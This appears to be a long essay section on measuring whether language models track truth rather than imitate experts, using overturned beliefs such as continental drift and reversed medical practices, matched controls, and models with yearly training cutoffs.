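The idea comes from a statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 10 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 10%. If every species has turned up many times, few are probably left to find. Similarly, a text with many monofacts (facts that appear only once) probably leaves out many true statements about its subject. A model whose probabilities match the real frequencies should then give unseen statements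 a share of its probability close to the share of monofacts in the text. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had earlier used this argument to show that such models must sometimes state falsehoods, because most unseen statements are false.

Uzunoglu and colleagues add that some unseen statements are much more likely to be true than others. They define a frontier of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true given the training data. Let μ be the fraction of training documents that contain monofacts, and ρ the fraction of the model's probability for unseen statements that falls outside the frontier. Leaving out terms for poor calibration and small samples, their main theorems put the expected probability *D* of stating an unseen truth in the range

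α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ *D* ≤ βμ.

The model can discover more when a larger share of its training data consists of facts seen once, and when its guesses stay close to the frontier. With α = 0.2, β = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, between 1% and 5% of its statements would be discoveries, but it would also make between one and four false statements on the frontier for every true one.

To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They trained the models on a November 2024 version of a database and tested them on materials that first appeared in a September 2025 version. A monofact here was a combination of chemical elements that occurred in only one training example. As the share of monofacts rose from zero to 100%, the fraction of test materials that the model gpt-oss-20b found within 16 attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8%.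 The trend persisted when the researchers held the variety of the training data constant, and it also appeared in a task about editing DNA sequences. The trend disappeared when they repeated the training data three or five times.

The model found more than a fifth of the materials even without monofacts in its fine-tuning data, so much of its ability must have come from elsewhere. The theorems also assume that the training text contains no false statements, which is a more basic limitation for overturned beliefs. They describe how a model might add a true statement to what it has read, but not how it might reject a false one. A model trained on the ulcer literature of 1980 could treat infection as a plausible cause and still give acid the probability that the literature gave it.

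### Training against a checker

Developers can also reward a model for passing an automatic check instead of for matching text. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, a model that answers correctly with probability *p* gets an average reward of *p*. This average is highest at *p* = 1, regardless of the fraction *q* of authors who hold a belief, which determined the best answer in pre-training.

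Mathematics has especially strict checkers. Proof-checking programs such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and results already proved. If all mathematicians believed a false conjecture, a model would get no reward for agreeing with them, because no valid proof of it would exist. Contradicting experts out of habit wouldn't help either, because the model would have to prove each of its own claims.

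A recent AI result in geometry shows what such a checker can establish. A polyhedron is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, and its diameter is the largest number of edges on the shortest route between any two corners. A cube has three dimensions, six faces and a diameter of three. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether the diameter of a shape with *n* faces in *d* dimensions is always at most *n* − *d*. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, with a diameter about 5% over the limit. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was still open after that. It says that the diameter is always at most some fixed polynomial in *n* and *d*. The question matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, because the textbook version moves along the edges of such a shape.

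The mathematician Gil Kalai organised an open online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a disproof on 24 November 2026. On the same day, it released a proof of the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture, another problem from Kalai's collaborations.

In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture without reading it, because it came with a Lean certificate. The smallest counterexample it constructs has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an AI model she asked. Nobody could have found such a shape by drawing examples, and trusting the result doesn't depend on anyone's intuition about it.

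However, the conjecture was not an overturned belief. Huiberts writes that some researchers expected it to be true and others false, while most would not have bet either way. If a simulator of these researchers answered "false" half the time, that answer would favour even a perfect truth-tracker over the simulator by a likelihood ratio of only 2. The proof is much stronger evidence, because a model could not copy it from experts who had none. It might still have come from simulating a mathematician with far more time, but this matters less in mathematics, because such a mathematician would also be working out what follows from the axioms.

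The result also does not show that the model succeeded because it was trained against a checker. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how much its researchers steered the work. A model trained mainly on text could also produce a proof that Lean accepts, since checking a finished proof is different from using the checker as a reward in training.

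The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a closer candidate for an overturned belief. It holds, roughly, that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) describes it as a foundational assumption of computer science and reports OpenAI's announcement that its models had disproved it. But researchers can build on an assumption without being confident that it is true, so counting the hypothesis as an overturned belief would require a record from before the announcement showing that most specialists expected it to hold.

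Most of the beliefs that historians would put in such a test have no automatic checker like Lean. Checking what causes ulcers requires treating patients and waiting for the results, which takes far too long to do for each of the millions of answers that developers must score in training. Developers can use the recorded results of old trials instead, but people still have to decide which ones to trust. Training on mathematics might also teach a model to follow evidence in general, or it might only teach it to write proofs, in which case the model could pass every check in Lean and still repeat whatever doctors believe about ulcers.

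## Choosing overturned beliefs and matched controls

No automatic checker can settle what causes ulcers or whether continents move, so the answer key for a test on such questions has to come from history. Many discarded scientific theories would make poor test items, because some never had the support of most specialists and others were overturned by experiments done after the date of the test.

### What to ask about each candidate

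A researcher who is considering a belief for a test with a given cutoff needs to know:

- whether most qualified specialists held the belief at the cutoff;
- whether it was false or only incomplete;
- whether evidence against it existed by the cutoff;
- whether that evidence had appeared in text that a model could learn from;
- how many specialists dissented.

Nobody polled geologists in 1930, so researchers have to reconstruct expert opinion from textbooks, reviews and conference records. Krill (2011), in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, lists 130 participants in the dispute over whether continents move, with the dates of their publications. Such a list helps, but people who publish on a controversy are not a random sample of their profession, because those who thought the matter settled may have written nothing about it.

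A strong consensus makes a better test item but is less likely to be wrong. In *What is Future-Proof Science?*, Vickers (2021) argues that a claim is safe from being overturned if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a scientific fact. According to Vickers, no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned. The word "diverse" leaves some room to exclude counterexamples, but if Vickers is roughly right, a test of overturned beliefs has to use weaker consensuses.

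Weaker consensuses provide less evidence per question. Suppose a simulator gives each answer as often as specialists of the time did. If 5% of them dissented, as in the earlier example, a correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of a truth-tracker that is right 70% of the time by 14. If 20% dissented, it multiplies them by only 3.5. A score of 14 out of 20 then favours the truth-tracker by about 100,000 to one, compared with 10¹³ to one with 5% dissent.

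### False or only incomplete

Whether a discarded theory counts as false depends partly on a long dispute in the philosophy of science. Scientific realists hold that a theory's success in predicting observations is a good reason to think it at least approximately true. In 1981 Larry Laudan replied with a list of theories that had been successful but false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reproduces the list, which includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston, and the ether thought to carry light. Laudan estimated that for every highly successful past theory we still think describes real things, there were half a dozen successful ones we no longer think do. Many philosophers read this as a *pessimistic induction*, the argument that because most successful theories of the past turned out false,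 today's probably will too.

Realists answer that successful theories were seldom entirely false. Psillos (1996) calls this the *divide et impera* (divide and rule) reply, and Philip Kitcher developed a similar one. They separate the parts of a theory that produced its successful predictions from the parts those predictions didn't need, and argue that later theories kept the former. For example, Augustin Fresnel derived equations for reflected light from a theory of the ether. Physicists later gave up the ether, but the equations survived in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Newton's law of gravity similarly survives as an approximation that follows from Einstein's theory when gravity is weak.

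A test item should therefore ask about a specific claim rather than a whole theory. "Is Newton's theory of gravity correct?" is a bad item because the theory is nearly right but strictly false. "Is heat a material substance?" is much better because current physics contradicts that claim outright, even though some results that scientists derived using the claim are still accepted.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that realists use today's theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it successful, so the two are bound to match. Realists reply that scientists can often identify the source of a success without knowing the later theory. Einstein, for instance, accepted that Newton's law explained most of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit before he explained the rest. A test designer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a test item only requires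 a claim that later evidence refuted, whether or not that claim contributed to the old theory's success.

Stanford's own argument against realism matters more for the design of a test. He points out that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence as well as the ones they accepted, and he infers that today's theories have *unconceived alternatives* too. In the ulcer case, someone had proposed the right alternative before the consensus changed. If nobody had, even a model that tracks truth well might only be able to doubt the accepted theory. A test item for that kind of case should ask whether the belief is true, without asking for the correct replacement.

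Neither argument shows how often a consensus is wrong. Laudan chose his examples because they were successful and false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124 and found that scientists still accepted 72% of them, had abandoned 15% and were debating 12%. His sources may have over-represented theories that survived, but the figures suggest that a sensible model should start by trusting experts. A test with equal numbers of overturned and upheld beliefs is therefore unlike ordinary science, where a model that doubted half of what it read would usually be mistaken in its doubts.

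The cutoff date also affects the supply of items. Ludwig Fahrbach estimates that the examples behind the pessimistic induction come from the first 5% of all scientific work ever done, because the volume of research has doubled every 15 to 20 years. An early cutoff therefore provides more overturned grand theories but much less text to train a model on. For recent decades, researchers can use changed medical recommendations and retracted papers instead.

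### Continental drift at the end of 1930

The belief that continents have never moved meets most of the requirements. From 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued that all the continents had once formed a single landmass, Pangea, and had since drifted apart. He pointed to the matching coastlines on either side of the Atlantic, and to similar fossils, living species and rock structures on continents that are now far apart (Pellegrini, 2019, *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*).

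Wegener also had evidence from ancient climates. An ice age that peaked about 280 million years ago left traces over almost half the Earth, including some of the hottest deserts. On a map of Pangea, these traces cluster around the South Pole. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, this explanation impressed even his critics.

One of Wegener's arguments was poor. Danish expeditions had measured Greenland's longitude several times, and the results seemed to show it moving west many metres a year. Plates move 3 to 10 centimetres a year, so the apparent movement was almost entirely measurement error. A truth-tracker should have given this argument little weight while still giving serious weight to the fossil and glacial evidence.

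There was already strong evidence against the main rival theory. Many geologists had believed that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled, and that old land connections between continents had collapsed to form ocean floor. Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, describes three findings that refuted this theory in the early twentieth century. The folded rocks of the Alps and Appalachians would have required an impossible amount of shrinking. Gravity measurements showed that continents float on denser material, so they could not sink. Radioactive rocks produce heat, which undermined the assumption of steady cooling. Wegener's proposal accounted for the fossil evidence that continents had once been connected, without requiring the connecting land to have sunk, which the gravity measurements ruled out.

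Oreskes rejects the usual explanation that geologists dismissed continental drift because nobody could say what moved the continents. Scandinavia has been rising since its ice sheet melted, which showed that the material beneath continents can flow, at least vertically. The Irish geologist John Joly proposed that radioactive heat periodically melted this material. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested that continents slide downhill under gravity. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that slow, heat-driven currents in the mantle carry the continents along, and geologists now generally accept a version of his idea.

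American geologists had other reasons for their hostility. Oreskes writes that they valued a method in which a scientist weighs several hypotheses against the observations, and thought Wegener had started with his theory and then looked for support. They also relied on John Henry Pratt's model of floating continents, which predicted gravity across the United States very precisely and seemed incompatible with drift. And they interpreted the past by analogy with the present, a practice that drift threatened by making the present arrangement of continents one among many. Of these reasons, only the success of Pratt's model was evidence against drift, and it supported the general idea of floating continents as much as Pratt's version.

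The consensus against continental drift was regional. Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, describes American earth scientists as united against drift and their European colleagues as more receptive. *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (2007) reports that Swiss and Dutch geologists enthusiastically accepted drift because it solved problems in the Alps and Indonesia. Most Italian geologists rejected it, as did the Belgians, who thought the breakup of a single continent was incompatible with the symmetry of the Earth's surface. The item therefore fails Vickers's standard and is usable only if "experts" means English-speaking, and above all American, geologists. A model trained on English text would mostly simulate this group, though Joly, Daly and Holmes also wrote in English.

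Historians also disagree about when American opinion hardened. *On the origin of continents*, in Works in Progress, says the American Association of Petroleum Geologists' 1926 symposium on continental drift cemented the North American consensus. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes both that the symposium turned American geologists against Wegener and that its papers were strong enough to justify rejecting every theory of moving continents. A cutoff at the end of 1930 is late enough on either account.

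By then both sides were in print in English. Krill dates the English translation of Wegener's book to 1924, Daly's *Our Mobile Earth* to 1926, a detailed comparison of South America and South Africa by the South African geologist Alexander du Toit to 1927, and the symposium volume to 1928. Some important texts came out just after the cutoff. Holmes presented his mechanism in 1927, but his full paper was not published until 1931. In the early 1930s, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis published their influential reply to the fossil evidence, which proposed that narrow land bridges had risen and sunk again.

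A simulator of American geologists in 1930 should answer no when asked whether Africa and South America were once joined and later moved apart. It would probably add that land bridges explain the similar fossils on the two continents and that the forces Wegener proposed were too weak. The right answer for a truth-tracker is less clear. Oreskes concludes that drift had both evidence and a causal explanation, which suggests that a truth-tracker should have favoured it. According to other accounts that Pellegrini discusses, scientists could not test the idea properly until they had the magnetic evidence of the 1950s and 1960s, in which case a truth-tracker should have been undecided. On either view, it should have given drift a much higher probability than American geologists did, so a test should record the model's probabilities as well as its yes or no.

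Researchers can also ask for an observation that geologists of 1930 had not yet made, such as the age of the Atlantic floor. If oceans are permanent, the floor should be about as old as the continents. If the Atlantic opened when the continents separated, its floor should be much younger. Geologists now know that the oldest ocean crust is about 180 million years old, while the oldest continental rock is about 4 billion years old. This version suits a base model, as does a question about the results of an antibiotic trial.

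### Evidence that was missing from the text

For over 30 years biologists believed that human cells have 48 chromosomes, when the usual number is 46. The belief came from Theophilus Painter, who counted chromosomes in slices of human testis in the 1920s. Carr (2020), in *Painter karyotype*, reproduces one of Painter's photographs and the drawing made from it, and attributes the error to a narrowing in one pair of chromosomes that made it look like two pairs.

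Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan corrected the human chromosome count with better preparations. They grew lung cells from four human embryos, used a drug to stop the cells mid-division, and soaked them briefly in a dilute solution to spread the chromosomes apart. In *The Chromosome Number of Man* (1956), they reported that all but 4 of 265 cells had 46 chromosomes.

Some evidence for 46 chromosomes had been available earlier, but mostly in pictures. Tjio and Levan judged that many published photographs of human chromosomes fitted 46 better than 48, including an excellent one in a 1953 book. The captions and articles around these photographs still gave 48. Other evidence went unpublished because researchers expected 48. Another Swedish team had repeatedly counted 46 in liver cells but suspended its study because it could not find the other two. Levan had earlier seen 48 in one cell from a laboratory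 culture and had taken that for the normal number. A text-only model would therefore have had little evidence against 48, however well it weighed what it had.

In other cases the evidence did not yet exist. In 1930 most biologists who had a view thought that genes were made of protein, because DNA seemed too simple a molecule to carry so much information. Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty published the first strong evidence for DNA in 1944, from experiments on bacteria. A truth-tracker in 1930 would have had no good reason to reject the protein hypothesis.

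| | Continents are fixed | Humans have 48 chromosomes | Genes are made of protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus in 1930 | Strong in America, mixed in Europe | Strong | Common assumption |
| Contrary evidence by 1930 | Extensive | Probably some, in images | Almost none |
| Contrary evidence in text | Yes | Very little | Almost none |
| Dissent | Substantial minority | Very little | Little |
| Use with a 1930 cutoff | Discriminating item | Check for leakage | Check for leakage |

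The chromosome and gene questions are still useful for detecting leakage. A text-only model with a 1930 cutoff has almost no way to learn from text before that date that humans have 46 chromosomes or that genes are made of DNA. It might guess one of them, but if it gives the modern answer to many such questions, its training data probably includes later text. Researchers could then give less weight to its correct answers about continental drift.

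### Upheld beliefs

Upheld beliefs are expert beliefs that survived a challenge. They can be used to detect a model that simply distrusts experts. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and dozens of scientists reported seeing its effects. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed a prism essential to the experiment. Blondlot's team went on reporting the same results, and physicists concluded that the rays did not exist. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, but most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed.

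Controls should still be unsettled at the cutoff, as the overturned beliefs are. A model that has read Wood's report can reject N-rays by repeating him, so a fair test on N-rays needs a cutoff before the autumn of 1904. For cold fusion, the cutoff would have to fall within weeks of the announcement. The American physicist Dayton Miller's challenge to relativity is a better match for continental drift in 1930. In the mid-1920s, Miller reported that his instruments had detected the Earth's motion through the ether, which relativity did not allow. Most physicists kept relativity, but a detailed reanalysis did not trace his results to temperature changes until 1955.

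Experts' reasons for dismissing a challenge may also be missing from the text. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) revisits a survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor arguing that the standard detectors, which send light through a vacuum, could not detect the waves. One physicist praised the paper as professionally written, but the physicists chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the same few people seemed to write and cite the journal's papers, and the paper resembled other attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements mostly through conversations with colleagues that language models have no access to.

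If they are right, a model may take a fringe paper too seriously because nobody bothered to answer it in print. It would then reject upheld beliefs that a simulator of experts should accept. Collins and Thorne allow that a model might learn similar criteria from patterns in text, but note that physicists would not want to rely on such statistics, which would screen out new ideas. Wegener's case supports this worry. French geologists dismissed his theory as the work of an amateur from another field, and a model that judged challengers only by reputation would treat him much like a crank.

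The problem is smaller where a challenge was so famous that experts answered it in writing. Collins and Thorne asked several chatbots whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them said no, often citing the large studies that found no link. Researchers can therefore prefer controls where critics had published objections by the cutoff but the decisive evidence came later, as with Miller. A truth-tracker would then have arguments on both sides to use.

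### The difference in rejection rates

A simple measure, *D*, combines the two kinds of item:

*D* = (share of overturned beliefs rejected) − (share of upheld beliefs rejected).

A model rejects a belief if it answers that the belief is false. Its score is the share of overturned beliefs it rejects minus the share of matched controls it rejects. Medical statisticians use the same calculation, called Youden's index, to judge how well a diagnostic test separates sick people from healthy ones.

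| Model | Overturned beliefs rejected | Upheld beliefs rejected | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Simulator of experts | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Truth-tracker | 60% | 10% | 0.5 |

The contrarian gets the highest score on overturned beliefs alone, but its *D* is 0. A perfect model would have a *D* of 1, and one that rejected upheld beliefs more often than overturned ones would have a *D* below 0.

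Small tests give imprecise scores. With 20 independent items of each kind, the truth-tracker's score of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.13, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the items came from only five theories of each kind, and the model got all the questions on a theory right or all of them wrong, the standard error would be about 0.26. A weak truth-tracker that rejected 15% of overturned beliefs and 5% of upheld ones would need about 70 independent items of each kind for its *D* of 0.1 to be twice the standard error.

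*D* can also be positive when a model doesn't track truth at all, if the two sets of beliefs had different amounts of dissent. Suppose 30% of specialists rejected the average overturned belief at the cutoff, but only 5% rejected the average upheld one. A simulator that gives each answer as often as specialists did would reject overturned beliefs 30% of the time and upheld ones 5% of the time, for a *D* of 0.25. Such an imbalance is likely because dissent tends to grow before a consensus falls. The selection criteria make it worse because they require contrary evidence in text, and dissenters usually wrote that text.

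The best remedy is to pair each overturned belief with an upheld one from a similar field and date that had a similar share of dissenters. The wording should also match, since many TruthfulQA answers can be guessed from negation alone. If good pairs are scarce, researchers can subtract the difference in dissent from *D*. In the example, this lowers the simulator's score from 0.25 to 0 and the truth-tracker's from 0.5 to 0.25. The correction works only if researchers use the model's probabilities or sample many answers. A simulator that always gives the majority view would reject 0% of both groups instead of 30% and 5%, so the correction would wrongly give it a negative score.

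Even when two challenges have equal numbers of supporters, one group may know more than the other. In 1930 the supporters of drift included du Toit, who had compared the rocks of South Africa and South America in person, and Holmes, a leading authority on radioactive heat. The supporters of a failed challenge may include few people with comparable knowledge. A model that gave extra weight to the best-informed specialists could then get a high *D* even on well-matched pairs. To rule this out, researchers would need to estimate dissent separately among those specialists and choose beliefs that most of them still held at the cutoff. Drift is a weaker item by that standard because several of the people who knew the evidence best had already accepted drift.

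## Dated text and changed medical verdicts

A historian has to reconstruct the consensus on a topic like continental drift from scattered books and letters. In medicine, experts publish dated recommendations and revise them, so researchers can search a large archive for changed verdicts instead of finding them one at a time.

Researchers can find overturned beliefs by dating each document, recording whether it supports or rejects a given claim, and keeping the claims for which the prevailing verdict changed. Claims that were challenged but kept their verdict can serve as upheld beliefs. For example, extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so in the 1980s many cardiologists prescribed drugs such as flecainide to suppress them. In 1989 a randomised trial found that patients on these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Most documents from 1985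 would support the treatment, and most from 1995 would reject it.

The review *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* gives these drugs as an example of *reversal*, in which doctors learn that a practice is useless or harmful. In *replacement*, by contrast, a better treatment takes over. When tenecteplase displaced alteplase as a clot-dissolving drug, the belief that alteplase works was still true. A search for changed recommendations finds both, but only reversals are overturned beliefs.

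### Reversed medical practices

For *A decade of reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues read all 2,044 original articles that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010, and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found the practice no better than a lesser treatment (a reversal), 138 (38%) confirmed that it was better, and the rest were inconclusive. Researchers are more likely to test practices that somebody already doubts, so the 40% doesn't apply to medicine as a whole. The 138 confirmed practices are convenient controls for the measure *D* because they come from the same journal and years as the reversals.

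A larger search by Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, covered 3,017 randomised trials that three leading journals published between 2003 and 2017, and found 415 possible reversals. It dropped 19 because systematic reviews, which pool all the trials on a question, contradicted them. Of the remaining 396, systematic reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109, and 78 had no review. Cancer medicine has even fewer confirmed cases. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* lists 64 reversals from 1,542 cancer trials, and 41 of them had no pooled analysis to support them.

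The unconfirmed cases can be unreliable as a record of which beliefs were wrong. One reversal on the 2019 list is the advice that women in their forties should have regular mammograms. The trial behind the reversal estimated that screening cut breast cancer deaths by 17%, with an uncertainty range from a 34% cut to a 4% increase. This result neither shows a benefit nor rules one out, and in 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force went back to recommending screening from age 40.

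Many well-confirmed reversals also fail the condition that evidence against the belief existed before it was overturned. National guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke, although few trials had tested them on stroke patients. In 2009, a trial of about 2,500 patients found clots in 10% of those with stockings and 10.5% of those without, and the stockings caused more skin damage and other harm. A truth-tracker in 2008 could have lowered its confidence because the evidence was so limited, but it had little reason to say that stockings don't work.

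Hormone therapy is a better item. In the 1990s many doctors prescribed hormones to women after menopause partly to prevent heart disease, because women who took them had fewer heart attacks. In 1998 a randomised trial in women who already had heart disease found no overall benefit. Most doctors kept prescribing until 2002, when the much larger Women's Health Initiative trial found more heart attacks among healthy women who took a common combination of hormones. Between those dates, a model that weighted randomised trials properly could have assigned a substantial probability to the belief being false, even though most doctors still held it.

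### How far models lag behind current advice

Several teams have built tests for language models from medical verdicts that changed. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) uses the abstracts of systematic reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that specialises in them. A small OpenAI model turned each review's aim into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked a sample of 100 and accepted 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts.

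Cochrane updates many of its reviews, and 1,535 questions had two or more versions. The verdict changed for 512 of these questions, which form a second dataset, MedChangeQA. The annotators checked all 512. One question is whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. A 2011 review concluded that better trials were needed, and a 2019 review concluded that antibiotics may reduce the risk.

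Only 115 of these changes resemble overturned beliefs, because the verdict moved directly between "supported" and "refuted". In 237 others the old verdict was "not enough information", and in the remaining 160 the new verdict was.

Vladika and colleagues tested eight models and concluded that all of them rely on outdated knowledge, but their scores support this only weakly. They used macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the three verdicts equal weight. Random guessing would score about 33 on the 512 changed questions. The models scored between 27 and 36 against the old verdicts and between 26 and 35 against the new ones. GPT-4o matched the old verdicts slightly better, while Llama 3.3 70B matched the new ones better. The test also makes models that often answer "not enough information" look outdated, because always giving that answer would match 46% of the old verdicts and 31% of the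 new ones.

The full dataset gives clearer evidence of a lag. Average scores were lower on questions from every year after 2016 than on those from any earlier year. The researchers also searched the public training text of one model, OLMo 2, and found that it mentions older reviews more often than recent ones. Training on such text exposes a model to the old verdict more often than the new one.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, used clinical guidelines instead of reviews. They linked successive versions of the same guideline and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about the differences, a set called TempoMed-Bench. The answer choices are the current advice, the outdated advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the outdated advice 15% of the time. When models were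 asked instead what the older guideline had recommended, their accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current advice. Access to search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on the older guidelines from 38% to 52% at best.

Accuracy on current advice was steadily lower for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at a model's cutoff. A model could answer some questions about guidelines from after its cutoff correctly without foresight, because committees usually base new advice on trials that came out years earlier, and its training data could include that evidence and the experts' reactions to it. The wording of the options may also give some answers away, as it did in TruthfulQA.

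The third test, ChronoEvo, puts the new advice in the prompt. For each of 1,709 revisions, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for a current recommendation. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised that the advice had changed in 98% of cases but included every part of the change in only 78%. Two clinicians graded 300 answers from the study's main model, Qwen3-4B, and found a wider gap, with 92% recognising the change and 52% including all of it. Some of the incomplete answers left out details that didn't affect their clinical correctness, but the clinicians judged 42% of them to be clinically wrong. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritise the new evidence reduced its use of outdated advice but didn't make its answers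 significantly more complete.

Most revisions in ChronoEvo added or adjusted advice, and only 148 removed or replaced earlier advice. The grading also rewards agreement with the new guideline. If a committee dropped a treatment on weak evidence, a model that tracks the truth might reasonably defend the old advice and lose marks for it.

These datasets can check whether a medical chatbot is up to date, but a perfect score on any of them would not show whether the model tracks the truth or simulates today's guideline committees. The answer key is the committees' latest verdict, which in most cases is already in the model's training data or in the prompt. A low score shows that a model lags behind the current consensus, which could happen because it imitates older experts or because it has learned little medicine.

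### Lead time

Changed verdicts can test for truth-tracking if researchers put the same question to a series of models whose cutoffs are a year apart. They can then compare the year in which the models' answer changes with the year in which the experts' verdict changes. For an overturned belief,

lead time = (year the literature's verdict flips) − (year the model's answer flips).

The literature flips in the first year when most new documents reject the belief and continue to do so in every later year. The models' answer flips at the cutoff of the first model that rejects the belief and is followed only by models that also reject it. If the literature on hormone therapy flipped in 2002 and the models' answer flipped at the 2000 cutoff, the lead time would be two years.

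A simulator of the average writer should have a negative lead time, meaning that it flips after the consensus does, because its training text also includes everything written before the consensus flipped. Suppose the same number of articles about a belief appears every year, and all of them support it for ten years and reject it afterwards. The share of articles that reject the belief *k* years after the change is *k*/(10 + *k*), which reaches one half when *k* is 10. A model that reproduced this share would therefore flip about ten years late. Giving more weight to recent text in training would shorten the delay, but it wouldn't make the simulator flip early.

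An upheld belief has no lead time because the literature never rejects it. Researchers can instead count how often models wrongly reject the belief in the years before the decisive study. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism is a possible control for the claim about hormone therapy. Both claims faced a prominent challenge in 1998, and in 2002 a Danish study of more than half a million children found no link between the vaccine and autism. A model that doubts recently disputed claims would reject both in 2000, while one that judges the evidence well should reject only the hormone claim. The match is imperfect because the challenge to hormone therapy came from a large randomised trial and the challenge to the vaccine came from a report on 12 children. A model that simulates well-informed experts might also reject only the hormone claim.

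The controls are also needed to account for luck. A model that answered at random until the literature flipped would lead by two years or more on a quarter of the overturned beliefs. It would also wrongly reject a quarter of the upheld beliefs at both of the last two cutoffs before the decisive study. If a model instead led by at least two years on 30% of overturned beliefs and wrongly rejected 10% of upheld ones at both cutoffs, the difference would be twice its standard error with 30 independent claims of each kind.

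If a model persistently led the literature only on beliefs that were later overturned, that would be evidence that it wasn't simulating the average writer. A short lead, however, might come from imitating the best-informed experts. Some specialists gave up on hormones for heart disease soon after the 1998 trial, and a model that imitated them would lead the literature by three or four years. Researchers therefore also need to find out when the leading specialists changed their minds. They should not date the change by formal reviews, because these can be years apart. The verdict on children's antibiotics changed at some point between the 2011 and 2019 reviews, so a simulator that drew on each new trial could seem to be ahead.

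A model's knowledge can be older than its cutoff suggests. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares ways of estimating the date a model treats as the present. One uses the verb tenses the model associates with each year, and another uses how well it predicts text from different dates. For OLMo2-1B, whose cutoff was December 2023, the tense method gave 2023 and the prediction method gave October 2018. If a model's medical knowledge is also several years older than its cutoff, the model could have some skill at judging evidence even with a lead time of zero.

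In a related test, *SCIENCEMETER* (2025) gave models new computer science papers and asked them to judge or produce claims from still later papers. An answer counted only if it was both correct and confident, and the best method scored 37.7%. The test measures how well models anticipate new findings, but most new findings add to what experts believe without contradicting it, and a good simulator could guess many of them.

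### Models with yearly cutoffs

The lead-time test needs a series of models that differ mainly in their cutoffs. Such series exist, mostly because economists want to know whether a model can predict share prices from news when its training data doesn't include what happened next.

| Family | Parameters | Cutoffs | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoriesLM | 110 million | 1900–1963 | Old news articles |
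| ChronoBERT | 149 million | 1999–2024 | Each model continues from the previous year's |
| ChronoGPT | 124 million, later 1.5 billion | 1999–2024 | Each model continues from the previous year's |
| PIT | 1.5 and 4 billion | 2013–2024 | One pass through web text in date order, with a copy saved each year |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 2013–2024 | Twelve models, each from scratch |

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, introduced the two Chrono families of 26 models each. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained the PIT models, the larger on a trillion tokens. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained each of their models on about 100 billion tokens. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists StoriesLM and other historical models, including some with cutoffs before 1931.

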